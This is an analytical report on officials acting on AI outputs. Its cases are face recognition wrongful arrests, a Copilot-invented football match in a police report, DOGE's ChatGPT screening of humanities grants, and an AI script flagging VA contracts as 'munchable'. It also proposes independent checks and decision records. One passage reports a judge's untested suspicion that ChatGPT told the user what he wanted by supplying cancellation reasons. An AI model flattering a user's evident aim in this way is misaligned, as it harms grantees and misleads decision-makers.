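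The grantees learned that ChatGPT had been used only because they sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision. They did not show who had selected the grants or by what criteria, and they contained no evidence of AI use. McMahon ordered the government to complete the record, and it produced about 3,700 more documents, including evidence of the prompt and the answers. She found that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete.

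In court, the government blamed ChatGPT for any discrimination between viewpoints. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. The Authors Guild, a writers' association that brought one of the lawsuits, says the ruling covers all of the more than 1,400 grantees. Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* reports that the government must withdraw the cancellation letters but does not have to pay the money immediately.

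McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated questions that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them to please him. Nobody tested this possibility, and the wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers. Fox asked whether each project related "at all" to diversity or inclusion, and almost any humanities project does.

It is also unclear how much ChatGPT changed the outcome. On March 12, before Fox began this review, Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden administration whose remaining money could "presumably be clawed back". Only about 40 grants from those years survived. Officials who mean to cancel nearly everything have little need for software to choose which grants to cut. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the government identified as DEI and canceled on that basis alone, but many of these might have been canceled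 anyway for another stated reason. Face recognition led police to Dillon, a man they would otherwise never have considered, whereas ChatGPT may mostly have supplied reasons for a decision that DOGE had already made.

### Contracts marked "munchable"

DOGE also used a language model at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans. An investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, republished by Truthout, describes how a DOGE software engineer with no background in health care or government wrote a script that passed contracts to a language model, which labeled the inessential ones "MUNCHABLE". The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, published the complete prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub.

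The prompt told the model to describe who each contract was with, what it provided and who benefited. An excerpt in the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* shows that the prompt also protected some categories, such as computer systems that directly support patient care. But direct care was hard to separate from everything else. ProPublica reported that the model marked a contract for internet connectivity as munchable because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". The model also flagged many audit and compliance contracts. In one answer it described the work as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" and then marked the contract for cancellation as a "soft service".

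Some errors were simple misreadings. The model put the value of more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia had used outdated and inexpensive models. A better one might have avoided this mistake, but it would still have had to guess what counts as essential. Brandon Roberts, one of the reporters, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that the prompt was "long and confusing" and full of ambiguities.

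Lavingia says he gave VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that no contract ended "without human review". VA staff told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Both accounts could be true, since someone could have reviewed every contract without colleagues knowing who it was. But neither account shows how carefully anyone reviewed the list, and putting the "munchable" contracts first encourages automation bias.

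The available records show the model's inputs and outputs, but not what officials did next. ProPublica reported that Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 canceled contracts, dozens more than the department had disclosed, and that the department's lists contained significant errors. Senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate. Without an accurate list of cancellations, outsiders cannot establish how many flagged contracts ended because of the flag. The case is therefore good evidence that an agency used a poor AI advisor, but much weaker evidence that its advice determined any decisions.

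### How many agencies use AI

The US government's latest annual inventory of its AI systems covers 2025 and lists 3,611 use cases at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 use cases a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

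The growth is less certain than the total. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives the 2024 figure as 2,133, which would make the increase 69 percent instead of 105. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, reports that NASA listed 425 use cases, up roughly 2,260 percent, which implies about 18 the year before. NASA alone therefore accounts for more than a fifth of the increase from 1,757. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that better reporting and new uses had probably both contributed.

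Agencies have to label some AI uses "high-impact", and these must meet minimum risk management standards. FedScoop found that agencies vary substantially in how they disclose these uses. A government-wide total of them would therefore depend on how strictly each agency applies the label as well as on how many risky systems it runs.

The inventory is also a poor guide to the kind of use that caused trouble in these cases. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, does not require agencies to list every use of AI in ordinary commercial products, only to certify that such uses exist. An official's question to ChatGPT or Copilot would probably fall into this category. The Defense Department is exempt from some of the reporting, as GAO, Congress's auditor, notes. And a use case may be a pilot with three users or a chatbot open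 to an entire department, so the total is a poor measure of how many decisions AI affects.

### Chatbot answers compared with face matches

In the arrests, the fan ban and the grant cancellations, somebody passed on a machine's output as an established fact. Dillon's warrant affidavit described the sergeant's search result as a "93% match". A fixture that Copilot had made up went into a police report, and ChatGPT's answers became "DEI Rationales". The next person to read the output received a conclusion without the information needed to judge it. Dillon's judge at least knew that police had used face recognition, but the safety panel in Birmingham and the acting head of the NEH did not know that they were reading a chatbot's output.

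A written answer is often easier to check than a similarity score, because nobody can tell from a score alone that a match is false. Anyone could have looked up West Ham's fixtures in a minute, and McDonald could tell from reading the rationales that some were nonsense. But text is much harder to trace. The result of a face search usually reaches an investigator with some indication of where it came from, while a sentence from Copilot looks like any other once an officer has pasted it into a report.

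The accuracy of language models is also harder to measure. NIST can run the same test on every face recognition product because every comparison has a right answer. Whether a grant relates to DEI has no right answer until somebody defines DEI, so no test could have shown Fox how often ChatGPT was wrong. Questions about football fixtures do have right answers, but officials can ask a language model about anything, and a good average score on a general test does not show how likely the model is to be wrong about one officer's question.

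A language model also lets one person repeat the same mistake many times. A false match usually endangers one innocent person at a time, while Fox put more than 1,100 grant descriptions through the same badly worded question. He needed no special system or training, and the officers in Birmingham could use a language model without permission.

| | Face recognition arrests | Fan ban, West Midlands | Humanities grants | VA contracts |
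|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials asked | Who is in this picture? | Not public | Does this relate "at all" to DEI? | Is this contract "munchable"? |
| What the software returned | Ranked faces with similarity scores | Claims about past matches, including an invented one | Yes or no, with a one-line reason | A label, a written reason and a contract value |
| What officials did with it | Named a suspect, often after a photo lineup | Put it in a letter and a report as fact | Copied it into the cancellation list as the "DEI Rationale" | Put the flagged contracts at the top of a list for review |
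| Trace in the stated reasons | None in some cases; a "93% match" in Dillon's | None | None | Unclear, since staff could not see who decided |
| How outsiders found out | Lawsuits and local reporters | A newspaper, MPs and a police inspector | A lawsuit and court-ordered documents | Reporters who examined the script and its results |
| Standard accuracy test | Yes, though mainly on mugshots and border photos | None for the question | None, since nobody defined DEI | None, since "munchable" has no fixed meaning |
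| Who could use it | Staff with access to a face search system | Any officer, even without permission | Anyone with a web browser | Anyone able to write a short script |

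## Independent evidence before acting on an AI output

In about half of the known wrongful arrests, a witness picked the innocent person from a photo lineup. Police took this as confirmation of the software's match, but the witness and the software were responding to the same resemblance.

### Why a lineup repeats the mistake

A lineup protects innocent suspects from unreliable witnesses. Police place the suspect among fillers, usually five, whom they know to be innocent. If the suspect is also innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, a witness who picks somebody will pick the suspect only about one time in six. Otherwise the witness will pick a filler, a harmless mistake that shows police not to rely on that witness.

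A lineup works as a check when detectives found the suspect for a reason unrelated to his face, such as a fingerprint or a tip. If they have the wrong man, he probably looks no more like the culprit than other men of his age and build. But a face search picks people who resemble the culprit, so an innocent suspect found this way is likely to look more like the culprit than the fillers do. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies mistaken identifications, made a similar point to the Washington Post, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*.

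Using a different photograph of the suspect does not solve the problem. In Porcha Woodruff's case, the search returned an old booking photo. Detroit police put an old driver's license photo in the lineup instead, and the victim still picked her.

### Testing the effect of gallery size

If lookalikes cause the problem, a bigger gallery should make it worse, because it is more likely to contain a close lookalike. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested this with 104 University of Notre Dame students. They used booking photos of adult Black men, the largest group in their collection, and randomly chose eight of the men to play culprits.

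The researchers searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images for each culprit, using ArcFace, the open-source algorithm that Cuellar and colleagues also tested. They left out the culprit's own photos, so the top result was always an innocent man. The average similarity between the culprit and the top result rose with gallery size, from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41, but the top results did not become more similar to the fillers.

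Each student first learned a culprit's face by holding one photo of him and sorting eight others, four of him and four of similar men, into two piles. This usually took one to five minutes, and nobody could continue until the piles were right. After a one-minute break, the student saw six lineup photos, one at a time in random order, and said whether each showed the culprit. Students who picked somebody rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Each student did this for six culprits, and the analysis covers 622 lineups.

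Some lineups contained the culprit and five fillers. The others had the same five fillers for each culprit but replaced the culprit with the top result from one of the galleries, so the right answer was to pick nobody.

| Who was in the lineup with the five fillers | Lineups | Picked the culprit or lookalike | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Average confidence of those who picked somebody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
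| The culprit | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

The two smaller galleries gave almost the same result. With 24,000 images, students picked the lookalike more than twice as often, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = .004 against the smallest gallery and .007 against the middle one). They picked someone from these lineups about as often as when the culprit was present.

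With the smaller galleries, the fillers worked as intended, and about one in five of the students' choices fell on the lookalike, close to the one in six expected in a fair lineup. With 24,000 images, about one in three of their choices did.

The results on confidence are weaker. Students who picked someone were more confident with the 24,000-image gallery than with the 5,000-image one (p = .012), but the difference from the 500-image gallery could easily be chance (p = .205). The averages also include students who picked a filler, so they do not show how sure students were about the lookalike. Argueta and colleagues conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Students were most confident when the culprit was present, so their confidence was still somewhat informative.

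Some features of the experiment probably made it easier than a real case. The students studied clear mugshots and saw the lineup a minute later, while the manager who picked Dillon waited more than two months. The researchers also chose fillers who resembled the culprit, which should make lineups fairer than choosing fillers who resemble the suspect. Real galleries are also much bigger. The search that led police to Robert Williams covered about 49 million images, although only people of his sex and race would likely be mistaken for the culprit.

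Other features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. The researchers searched with a good mugshot. A search with a blurry security camera still may return someone who looks more like the blurry image than like the culprit, and a witness who saw the culprit might reject that person more easily. The largest gallery also came from a later version of the photo collection, so size was not the only difference. The statistical tests count every lineup separately, although each student saw six. There were also only eight culprits, all from one demographic group, so a few unusual faces could have affected the results. The experiment is good evidence that large galleries can make a lineup unreliable, but it doesn't show how often this happens in police work.

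### How much a witness's choice is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. For a lineup, it is the chance that a witness picks the suspect if he is guilty, divided by the chance that the witness picks him if he is innocent. The odds of guilt after the lineup are then

odds before × likelihood ratio.

Students picked the culprit in 54.9 percent of the lineups that included him. They picked the lookalike from the largest gallery in 20.2 percent of the lineups that included that lookalike, so the likelihood ratio is 54.9 / 20.2, or about 2.7. For the lookalike from the smallest gallery, the rate was 8.2 percent and the ratio is 54.9 / 8.2, or about 6.7.

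Suppose a detective thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 0.25, that the man the software returned is the culprit. A witness then picks him. If he came from the largest gallery, the pick multiplies the odds by 2.7, to about 0.68, which is a 40 percent chance of guilt. If he came from the smallest gallery, it multiplies them by 6.7, to about 1.7, which is a 63 percent chance. The same pick therefore leaves him probably innocent in the first case and probably guilty in the second. A judge would need to know about the search, as well as the pick, to tell these cases apart.

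These figures are illustrative. The starting odds are an assumption, and the ratio of 2.7 compares different groups of students, since no student saw both a lineup with the culprit and one with a lookalike from the largest gallery. Two of the culprits were also different. Even without these problems, there were so few lineups that the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.1, which would put the chance of guilt between 31 and 51 percent. If galleries of tens of millions return even closer lookalikes, the ratio would be lower still, and at a ratio of 1 a witness's choice would not change the chance of guilt.

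Evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face can be much stronger. Suppose phone company records can show whether a suspect's phone was near the crime, and that it would be for nine in ten culprits but only one in twenty innocent lookalikes. Finding the phone there would have a likelihood ratio of 18, raising a 40 percent chance of guilt to about 92 percent. Finding that it was not there would lower the chance to about 7 percent. O'Connell's search for Dillon's license plates was a weaker version of this test.

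A detective can multiply likelihood ratios like this only if the two pieces of evidence do not share a cause of error. A phone's location meets this condition because it does not depend on whether the phone's owner looks like the culprit. An officer's comparison of the two faces adds little to a face match, because a resemblance that misled the software can also mislead the officer.

### People checking the software's candidates

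An analyst normally reviews the candidate list before anyone shows a photo to a witness. Argueta and colleagues review three studies of how well examiners do this. In a 2015 study by David White and colleagues, professional examiners were right about 70 percent of the time when they compared a picture with the eight most similar passport photos from a gallery of more than a million. Rebecca Heyer and colleagues (2018) gave Australian government examiners lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. With longer lists, the examiners made more false matches and fewer correct ones, and their faster judgments were more accurate.

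Eden Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared lists from older and newer algorithms. A modern algorithm fills the list with people who look alike, and examiners using these lists were worse at finding the right person when he was there and at rejecting everyone when he was not. Better software may still reduce total mistakes, since it more often puts the right person on the list. But the remaining mistakes are harder for a person to catch, so an agency can't assume that its human check will work as well after it upgrades its software.

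Robert Williams's case shows how examiners can miss warning signs. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan et al., 2025) reports that a Michigan State Police analyst searched with a probe image that police rated as poor and got 243 candidates from each of two algorithms. One algorithm ranked Williams's expired license photo ninth. His current license photo was also in the gallery but did not appear on that list, and neither photo appeared on the other. If Williams had been the man in the probe image, the searches should probably have returned him at least once more. The analyst instead reported several features that the probe image and his photo had in common.

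Merino and colleagues also tested how well people compare faces when one picture is poor. They showed 100 participants pairs of photos, one sharp and one reduced until the eyes were 5 to 30 pixels apart. At 10 pixels, participants were right 50.7 percent of the time and rated their confidence at 77 percent. At 5 pixels, they were right 35.9 percent of the time but still rated their confidence at 70.7 percent. The researchers chose difficult pairs, so accuracy on ordinary faces would probably be higher. Training does not remove the problem. In an earlier study they cite, 17 forensic experts scored 94 to 99 percent on the best pictures and 45 to 54 percent on the worst.

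These studies measure how hard it is to compare faces. They do not isolate automation bias, which would require showing the same pictures to people with and without the software's suggestion. An examiner may confirm a wrong match because they defer to the software or because the faces look alike. Warning examiners about automation bias would do little in the second case.

Software can also help people judge evidence. Argueta and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Lauren Kelso and colleagues used an AI tool to analyze what witnesses said about their choice from a lineup. The tool was better than people on their own at predicting whether a witness was right. Because it analyzed a different kind of information, the witness's words, its mistakes did not have to match those of the person it advised.

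### Policies that treat a match as a lead

A rule that a match is only an investigative lead does little unless it tells officers what to do next. The ACLU points out that the Jacksonville Beach order does not set a minimum quality for the probe image or explain how to build a lineup around someone the software suggested. It also does not specify what to tell the judge or whether a supervisor must review the case. The training material for FACES, the Florida search system, says "independent investigation is required" without explaining how to do one.

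The Washington Post investigated how departments followed such policies. Its reporters identified 75 departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Seventeen of those gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to confirm the matches, according to Biometric Update. The Post reported in January 2025 that 15 of the remaining 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy, according to *Arrested by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the Post's reporting. Officers often confirmed a match only by comparing the faces themselves or by showing a witness a lineup.

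Fifteen of 23 is 65 percent of departments, not of arrests, and the Post could study only departments that kept records and shared them. Departments with poor records might be worse. But the finding shows that a lead-only policy often fails to change what officers do. The police department in the Osorio lawsuit also had such a policy, according to ID Tech.

One of the Post's cases shows why officers break these rules. Two men had beaten a security guard on a train platform outside St. Louis. According to the Post's account, quoted in Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases*, the detective studied the footage, asked around homeless shelters and repeatedly called the victim, who had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. Months later the detective tried a face search with a blurry still. The search led police to Christopher Gatlin, who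 spent 16 months in jail. Argueta and colleagues list his case among those in which a witness picked an innocent person from a lineup. Detectives are most tempted to use face recognition when they have no other evidence, which is also when a false match is hardest to catch.

### Rules in Detroit, Indiana and New Jersey

Detroit agreed to more specific rules in June 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), police may not hold a lineup based on a face recognition match unless they have "independent and reliable evidence" linking the suspect to the crime. A match followed by a lineup identification is never enough to request an arrest warrant. The detective must write down the other steps that established probable cause, and two supervisors must approve the request.

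Several smaller rules deal with the lineup. Police may not use the photo that the search returned or tell the witness that software suggested anyone. They must show the photos one at a time and record how confident the witness is. An analyst must note how many other photos of the suspect were in the gallery but did not come up in the search, because missing matches were the warning sign in Williams's case. The ban on using the same photo will probably help least, since Woodruff's lineup already used a different one.

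These rules would probably have prevented Dillon's arrest. O'Connell would have needed evidence linking Dillon to the crime before he could request a lineup, and his only attempt to find any, the license plate search, found nothing. The rules also protect an innocent man who has no alibi, because police need evidence of his guilt and cannot go ahead just because they failed to rule him out. But some guilty people will stay free when a match is all that police have, and the attack near St. Louis might have stayed unsolved.

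The ACLU lawyer Phil Mayor said that Detroit police could still start from a match and then do "old-fashioned police work" (Fortune, 2024). A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years, until 2028, which may matter as much as its wording. After Williams's arrest in 2020, Detroit police wrote a face recognition policy that required three sign-offs, according to the department's statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). If that policy was in force by February 2023, it did not prevent Woodruff's arrest. No known wrongful arrest in Detroit has come after the settlement, but such cases can take years to become public.

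Indiana has a similar law. Once a face search has identified a suspect, Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) forbids a lineup unless police also have "other evidence, in addition to" the search that points to that person's guilt. The law took effect on July 1, 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025), although Argueta and colleagues date it to 2026.

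The original bill required a "basis, independent of" face recognition, but a state senate committee replaced those words with weaker ones (Indiana General Assembly, *Senate Bill No. 141*, 2025). Evidence can be additional without being independent. An officer who looks at the match and decides that the faces are the same has arguably produced "other evidence", even though the software chose the face. Courts may read the law more strictly, but keeping the word "independent" would have settled the question.

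The law also covers only lineups. The ACLU's complaint says that Indiana, like Detroit, prohibits arrests based only on a match and a lineup, but this section of the code does not mention arrests. Police who skip the lineup and arrest somebody on the match alone would not break it, although they would still need probable cause. If police break the lineup rules, the accused can use this in court to argue that the witness was mistaken, but the Indiana Code does not require the court to throw out the identification.

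Other parts of the law should make lineups fairer in general. Under the committee's version, the person running the lineup must not know which photo shows the suspect, and the fillers must match the witness's description of the culprit. The Indiana Lawyer reports that the final law also requires police to tell witnesses that the culprit may not be in the lineup. Matching fillers to the description is better than matching them to the suspect, but a description such as "white, thirties, beard" fits thousands of people. The lookalike may still stand out because he resembles the culprit in ways the witness didn't describe.

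New Jersey has not decided how to regulate police face recognition, more than seven years after police there arrested Nijeer Parks. In October 2026, lawmakers took up several bills on police technology, including one on face recognition and arrest warrants (Migueis, 2026, *License Plate Tracking and Police AI*). The sponsors want to learn how police use the technology before they choose restrictions (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*). *Assembly, No. 759* (New Jersey Legislature, 2026), a separate bill, would only require the attorney general to study police use and recommend a policy. This caution makes some sense, because nobody knows how many searches police run or how many go wrong. But lawmakers do not need those numbers to see that a lineup built around a search result is a poor check on it.

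### Bans and how police got around them

Some cities have banned police face recognition altogether. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) argues for such bans on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He says that police have repeatedly shown they can't be trusted with the technology, and that it would be too dangerous even if it were fully accurate. The Post's findings support the first argument. The second does not depend on wrongful arrests, since police could still use error-free software to identify anyone from a photograph.

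By May 2024, 21 cities and counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police use of face recognition, according to a trade group that MacMillan (2024) cites in the Washington Post. MacMillan found that officers in two of the largest cities with bans had asked other police forces to run searches for them. San Francisco police made at least five such requests after the city's ban took effect in 2019, and none produced a match. Austin police received results from at least 13 searches after their city's 2020 ban, and one officer replied to a set of photos, "That's him! Thank you very much." Police in Leander, a suburb that had Clearview AI, ran all of these searches, at least six of them at the request of Austin police.

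Austin's ban already covered "information obtained" from face recognition, so officers could not claim to have found a gap in it. Both departments said nobody had authorized the searches. The San Francisco department faced no consequences from the city and would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

Elsewhere the rules are less clear. Police in Easthampton and Northampton, two Massachusetts cities with bans, told The Markup (2021) that they could still use results from other agencies. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that Northampton's law had no such exception. Police may also get results without asking for them. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that the city's police sent out flyers with suspects' pictures, which other agencies might run through their own software. The police department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Dillon's case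 began with a similar bulletin, though Jacksonville Beach had no such ban.

The known violations do not show that bans are useless. Without a ban, Austin might have run far more than thirteen searches in nearly four years, though there is no earlier figure for comparison. But officers who use the software secretly have a reason to hide the match, and then nobody can ask whether later evidence was independent of it. In one Austin case, prosecutors said that the suspect had the same hand tattoo as the robber and had worn the same clothes in a social media video. The man, who said he was innocent, was awaiting trial when MacMillan wrote. Because the software had not chosen him for his tattoo, the tattoo could be good evidence even if the search that led to him was forbidden.

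### What counts as independent of a language model

A face search compares only faces, so a detective can check a match against almost any other kind of evidence. A language model can write about any subject, so an official cannot judge from the subject of the evidence whether it is independent of the model. The official has to ask how the evidence was produced and whether it would look different if the model were wrong.

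A second answer from the same model is often not independent evidence. If Copilot invents a football match, asking it again may produce the same match or a different mistake, and neither is a check on the first answer. A model from another company is a better check, but it is hard to know how much better, because companies train their models on much of the same text and two models that agree may have learned the same error. A model's explanation of its answer is not a check. When ChatGPT wrote a reason for linking a grant to DEI, the reason was part of the output that Fox needed to test.

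A factual claim is usually easy to check against a source that existed before anyone asked the model. West Midlands Police could have asked the Dutch commanders to read the draft report. A web search is less safe, because the model may have learned the claim from the same page that confirms it, or a language model may have written that page.

Officials also have to check what the model left out. A model asked for evidence that a group of fans is dangerous can return a list of real incidents. Looking up each one will confirm that the list is accurate, but will not reveal the matches that passed off peacefully. As with the lookalike problem, the question determined what kind of evidence would turn up. The remedy is to have somebody look for evidence on the other side, preferably before seeing the model's answer.

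Some questions, such as whether a grant "relates to DEI", have no factual answer to look up. The only independent check is the judgment of another person who applies a written definition and has not yet seen the model's answer. The staff ratings at the National Endowment for the Humanities were close to this. Because Fox asked ChatGPT about grants that the staff had marked "N/A", every yes it gave contradicted someone who knew the agency's work. A careful official would have treated the disagreement as a reason to read the application.

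Language models can also weaken checks that used to be independent. Others often check claims against an officer's own report of what happened, but some police departments now use software that drafts these reports. If a model drafts the report and the officer signs it, a later reader can't easily tell which details the officer remembered and which the model supplied. Biometric Update reports that the ACLU sees no reason to let AI replace the record of an officer's "subjective experience". New Jersey lawmakers are considering a bill on AI-written reports.

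Independent checks take time, and officials usually turn to a language model to save time. Reading more than 1,100 grant applications would have taken Fox weeks or months. An agency could instead check a random sample of the answers to learn how often the model is wrong. That may be enough to decide whether to use the model for sorting mail. But it does little for a scholar whose grant was not in the sample, so an agency that wants to take something away from a particular person still has to check that person's case.

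## Keeping a record of what the AI said and how it was used

Police in Coral Springs, Florida, attach the message "Please do not document this investigative lead" to every face search result. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) reports that the department tells officers to leave face recognition out of their written reports. Ryan Gallagher, a deputy chief, said that Florida's public disclosure laws exempt investigative techniques and that the department would reveal the source of a lead if asked in a criminal proceeding.

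That promise is worth little, because a defense lawyer who reads a report that doesn't mention a face search has no reason to ask about one, and by the time of a trial the officer may not remember how the name came up. Florida's exemption also only concerns who may see a document, so police could record a search and keep the record secret, as they do with informants' names. The search software in Coral Springs may well keep its own log, but nobody who reads the case file would know to look for it.

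In the case of Kimberlee Williams, the Oklahoma woman arrested by Maryland police, the information disappeared without any such instruction. In December 2019 somebody impersonated a customer at a SunTrust bank branch in Potomac, Maryland, and withdrew money from the customer's account. A bank investigator sent a security camera picture to CrimeDex, an email list for police and private investigators. According to The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, someone on the list ran the picture through face recognition and sent back Williams's name and photo.

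The investigator told Montgomery County police about this in a memo of March 3, 2020, which mentioned "facial recognition software". The ACLU (2026) wrote to the county's police chief on Williams's behalf that the memo left out who ran the search, which picture they used, how many other people the software suggested, and who compared the photos afterwards. That April, one detective wrote in an email that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and wanted "a separate verification". The ACLU found no sign that anybody did one.

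A different detective signed the application for charges. He wrote that the bank investigator had "developed Williams as the suspect" and did not mention the software. Yu and Wessler report that the bank told police in two other counties even less, only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case. Williams spent six months in jail after a stranger's software result was presented as a bank employee's finding in one county and, in the next two, as an identification backed by the first county's suspicion.

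Six years later, her lawyers still do not know who ran the search. That person has probably never learned that the match was false, and may have sent out other false matches. Montgomery County police now have a policy for their own searches, but the ACLU objects that it does not cover outside results and wants the department to stop relying on those results. A milder rule would let detectives use an outside result only if the full record of the search comes with it. This would exclude an anonymous reply on an email list but allow a documented search by a neighboring department.

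### What belongs in a decision record

Before each search, the record should show who asked for it, for which case and for what purpose. The purpose is easy to leave out because everyone involved knows it at the time. Miami's police kept detailed search logs, but these listed a "Positive ID" in some cases where the victim already knew the suspect, perhaps because officers only wanted to find his social media accounts. Without knowing the purpose, a reader cannot tell whether the software identified the suspect or was used to look up someone already identified.

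An outsider needs the probe image as police collected it and every edited version, since sharpening a face or pasting in a feature may change which people the search returns. The record also needs the software's name, version and settings, along with the gallery searched and its date. A similarity score can't be interpreted without knowing the software version that produced it, and the gallery's date shows whether the culprit's photo could have been in it.

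The record should also include searches that return nothing. If an operator gets no result at a threshold of 45 and then two leads at 42, a detective who sees only the leads won't know that the search at the higher threshold found nothing.

The record should include every candidate the system returned, with rank and score. Without the full list, a reader could mistake one possible match among 243, with a dozen others scoring almost as high, for an identification. The analyst should then write down which candidate he or she chose and why, naming the features that agree and those that do not, before anyone shows a photo to a witness. If a second examiner looks at the list, the record should include that examiner's view too, especially if it differs.

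The record should have a separate, required field for evidence against the match. Officers have little reason to volunteer this evidence, and its absence is easy to miss in an ordinary case file. With a required field, an officer must either report the evidence or sign a statement that there is none. This would not stop a dishonest officer, but officers could no longer say they forgot to mention it.

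The last fields are what the agency did with the output and how the case ended. Agencies have the least immediate use for the outcome, but recording it may do the most good in the long run. The ACLU believes that Dillon's photographs are still in the gallery that produced the false match. A Lee County deputy had already identified him through a face search in April 2023, after an altercation at a bar (it is unclear from the complaint whether that identification was right). If police attached outcomes to gallery photos, the next analyst to see Dillon's face on a candidate list would also see that an earlier match had wrongly put him in jail. With outcomes for every search, a department could also calculate how often its leads are wrong, which nobody knows today.

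### The Dillon search, field by field

The table below applies these fields to the search that led to Dillon's arrest. It relies on the amended complaint, and his lawyers believe many of the gaps existed but have not yet proved it.

| Field | What exists, by the ACLU's account | Missing or not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Request and purpose | O'Connell's bulletin of late November 2023, asking nearby agencies to help identify the man | Any request form or approval for the search |
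| Input and edits | The pictures in the bulletin, probably photos of a computer screen | Which picture Walters searched, any edits, any check of its quality |
| System, version and gallery | "A facial recognition program", in O'Connell's notes | The algorithm, its version and settings, the gallery and its date |
| Full output | One name and "93% match" | How many other candidates came back, and their scores |
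| Choice and reasons | Walters's email of December 15 | Why he chose Dillon; a second examiner's view |
| Contrary evidence | The plate search that found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county | The phone call in which Dillon denied everything and described his scar |
| Use made of the result | The lineup request and the warrant affidavit | A warning that the result was only a lead; a supervisor's review |
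| Outcome | Prosecutors dropped the charges on October 24, 2024 | A review by either agency of what went wrong |

The rows with the least information cover the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which ran the search. The ACLU alleges that the office did not require staff to document which images they submitted, which algorithm they used, how many candidates came back or what they told the other agency. The office may still have a computer log that covers some of this, and the lawsuit may bring it out. But O'Connell did not have such a log when he swore the affidavit, and nothing suggests that he asked for one.

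The row on contrary evidence includes the negative plate search. An analyst put it in writing, so Dillon's lawyers could find it later and use it against the police. Better records would not have stopped O'Connell from leaving it out of the affidavit. According to the ACLU, the phone call appears nowhere in the file, so what we know of it comes from Dillon's memory, and a jury will have to decide whether to believe him.

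### Prompts, drafts and edits

A record of a language model's advice needs the same fields and several more, the most important being the exact prompt. McMahon could criticize the humanities cancellations in such detail because she could read Fox's question. The public cannot do the same for the West Midlands fan ban, because MPs did not publish the officer's question to Copilot.

The user's question is only part of what the model receives. The vendor, and sometimes the agency, adds standing instructions that the user may never see, such as a rule to be brief or to prefer certain sources. Many systems also search the web or the agency's own files and give the model what they find. The record should include the instructions and copies of the retrieved documents, not just links, because web pages may change.

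The record should also include every draft. An official who asks the AI the same question three times and uses the third answer has made a choice, much as an analyst does who picks the ninth face on a list of possible matches. The two discarded answers may have contradicted the one in the report. The final document should be kept with the draft it came from, so that a reader can see what the official changed. Corrections show that the official read the draft. If an official changed nothing in forty drafts, a supervisor would want to ask whether they had read them, though it is possible that none needed changes.

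Police reports are the clearest test of this because courts and lawyers treat them as the officer's own account. In 2024 Axon, the company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, released Draft One, which transcribes body camera audio and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative for the officer to edit and sign. Draft One originally did not save the model's draft, so once the officer had moved the text into the report, nobody could tell which sentences the model had written. The Electronic Frontier Foundation reported in July 2025 that this was deliberate, and that an Axon product manager had explained it as a way to spare police and prosecutors extra disclosure work.

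If a report produced this way describes a threat that nobody can hear on the recording, the officer can say that the software added it and he missed it. He may be telling the truth, or he may have typed the sentence himself. Unless the software's draft was saved, a defense lawyer cannot tell which happened, and an officer who is telling the truth cannot prove it.

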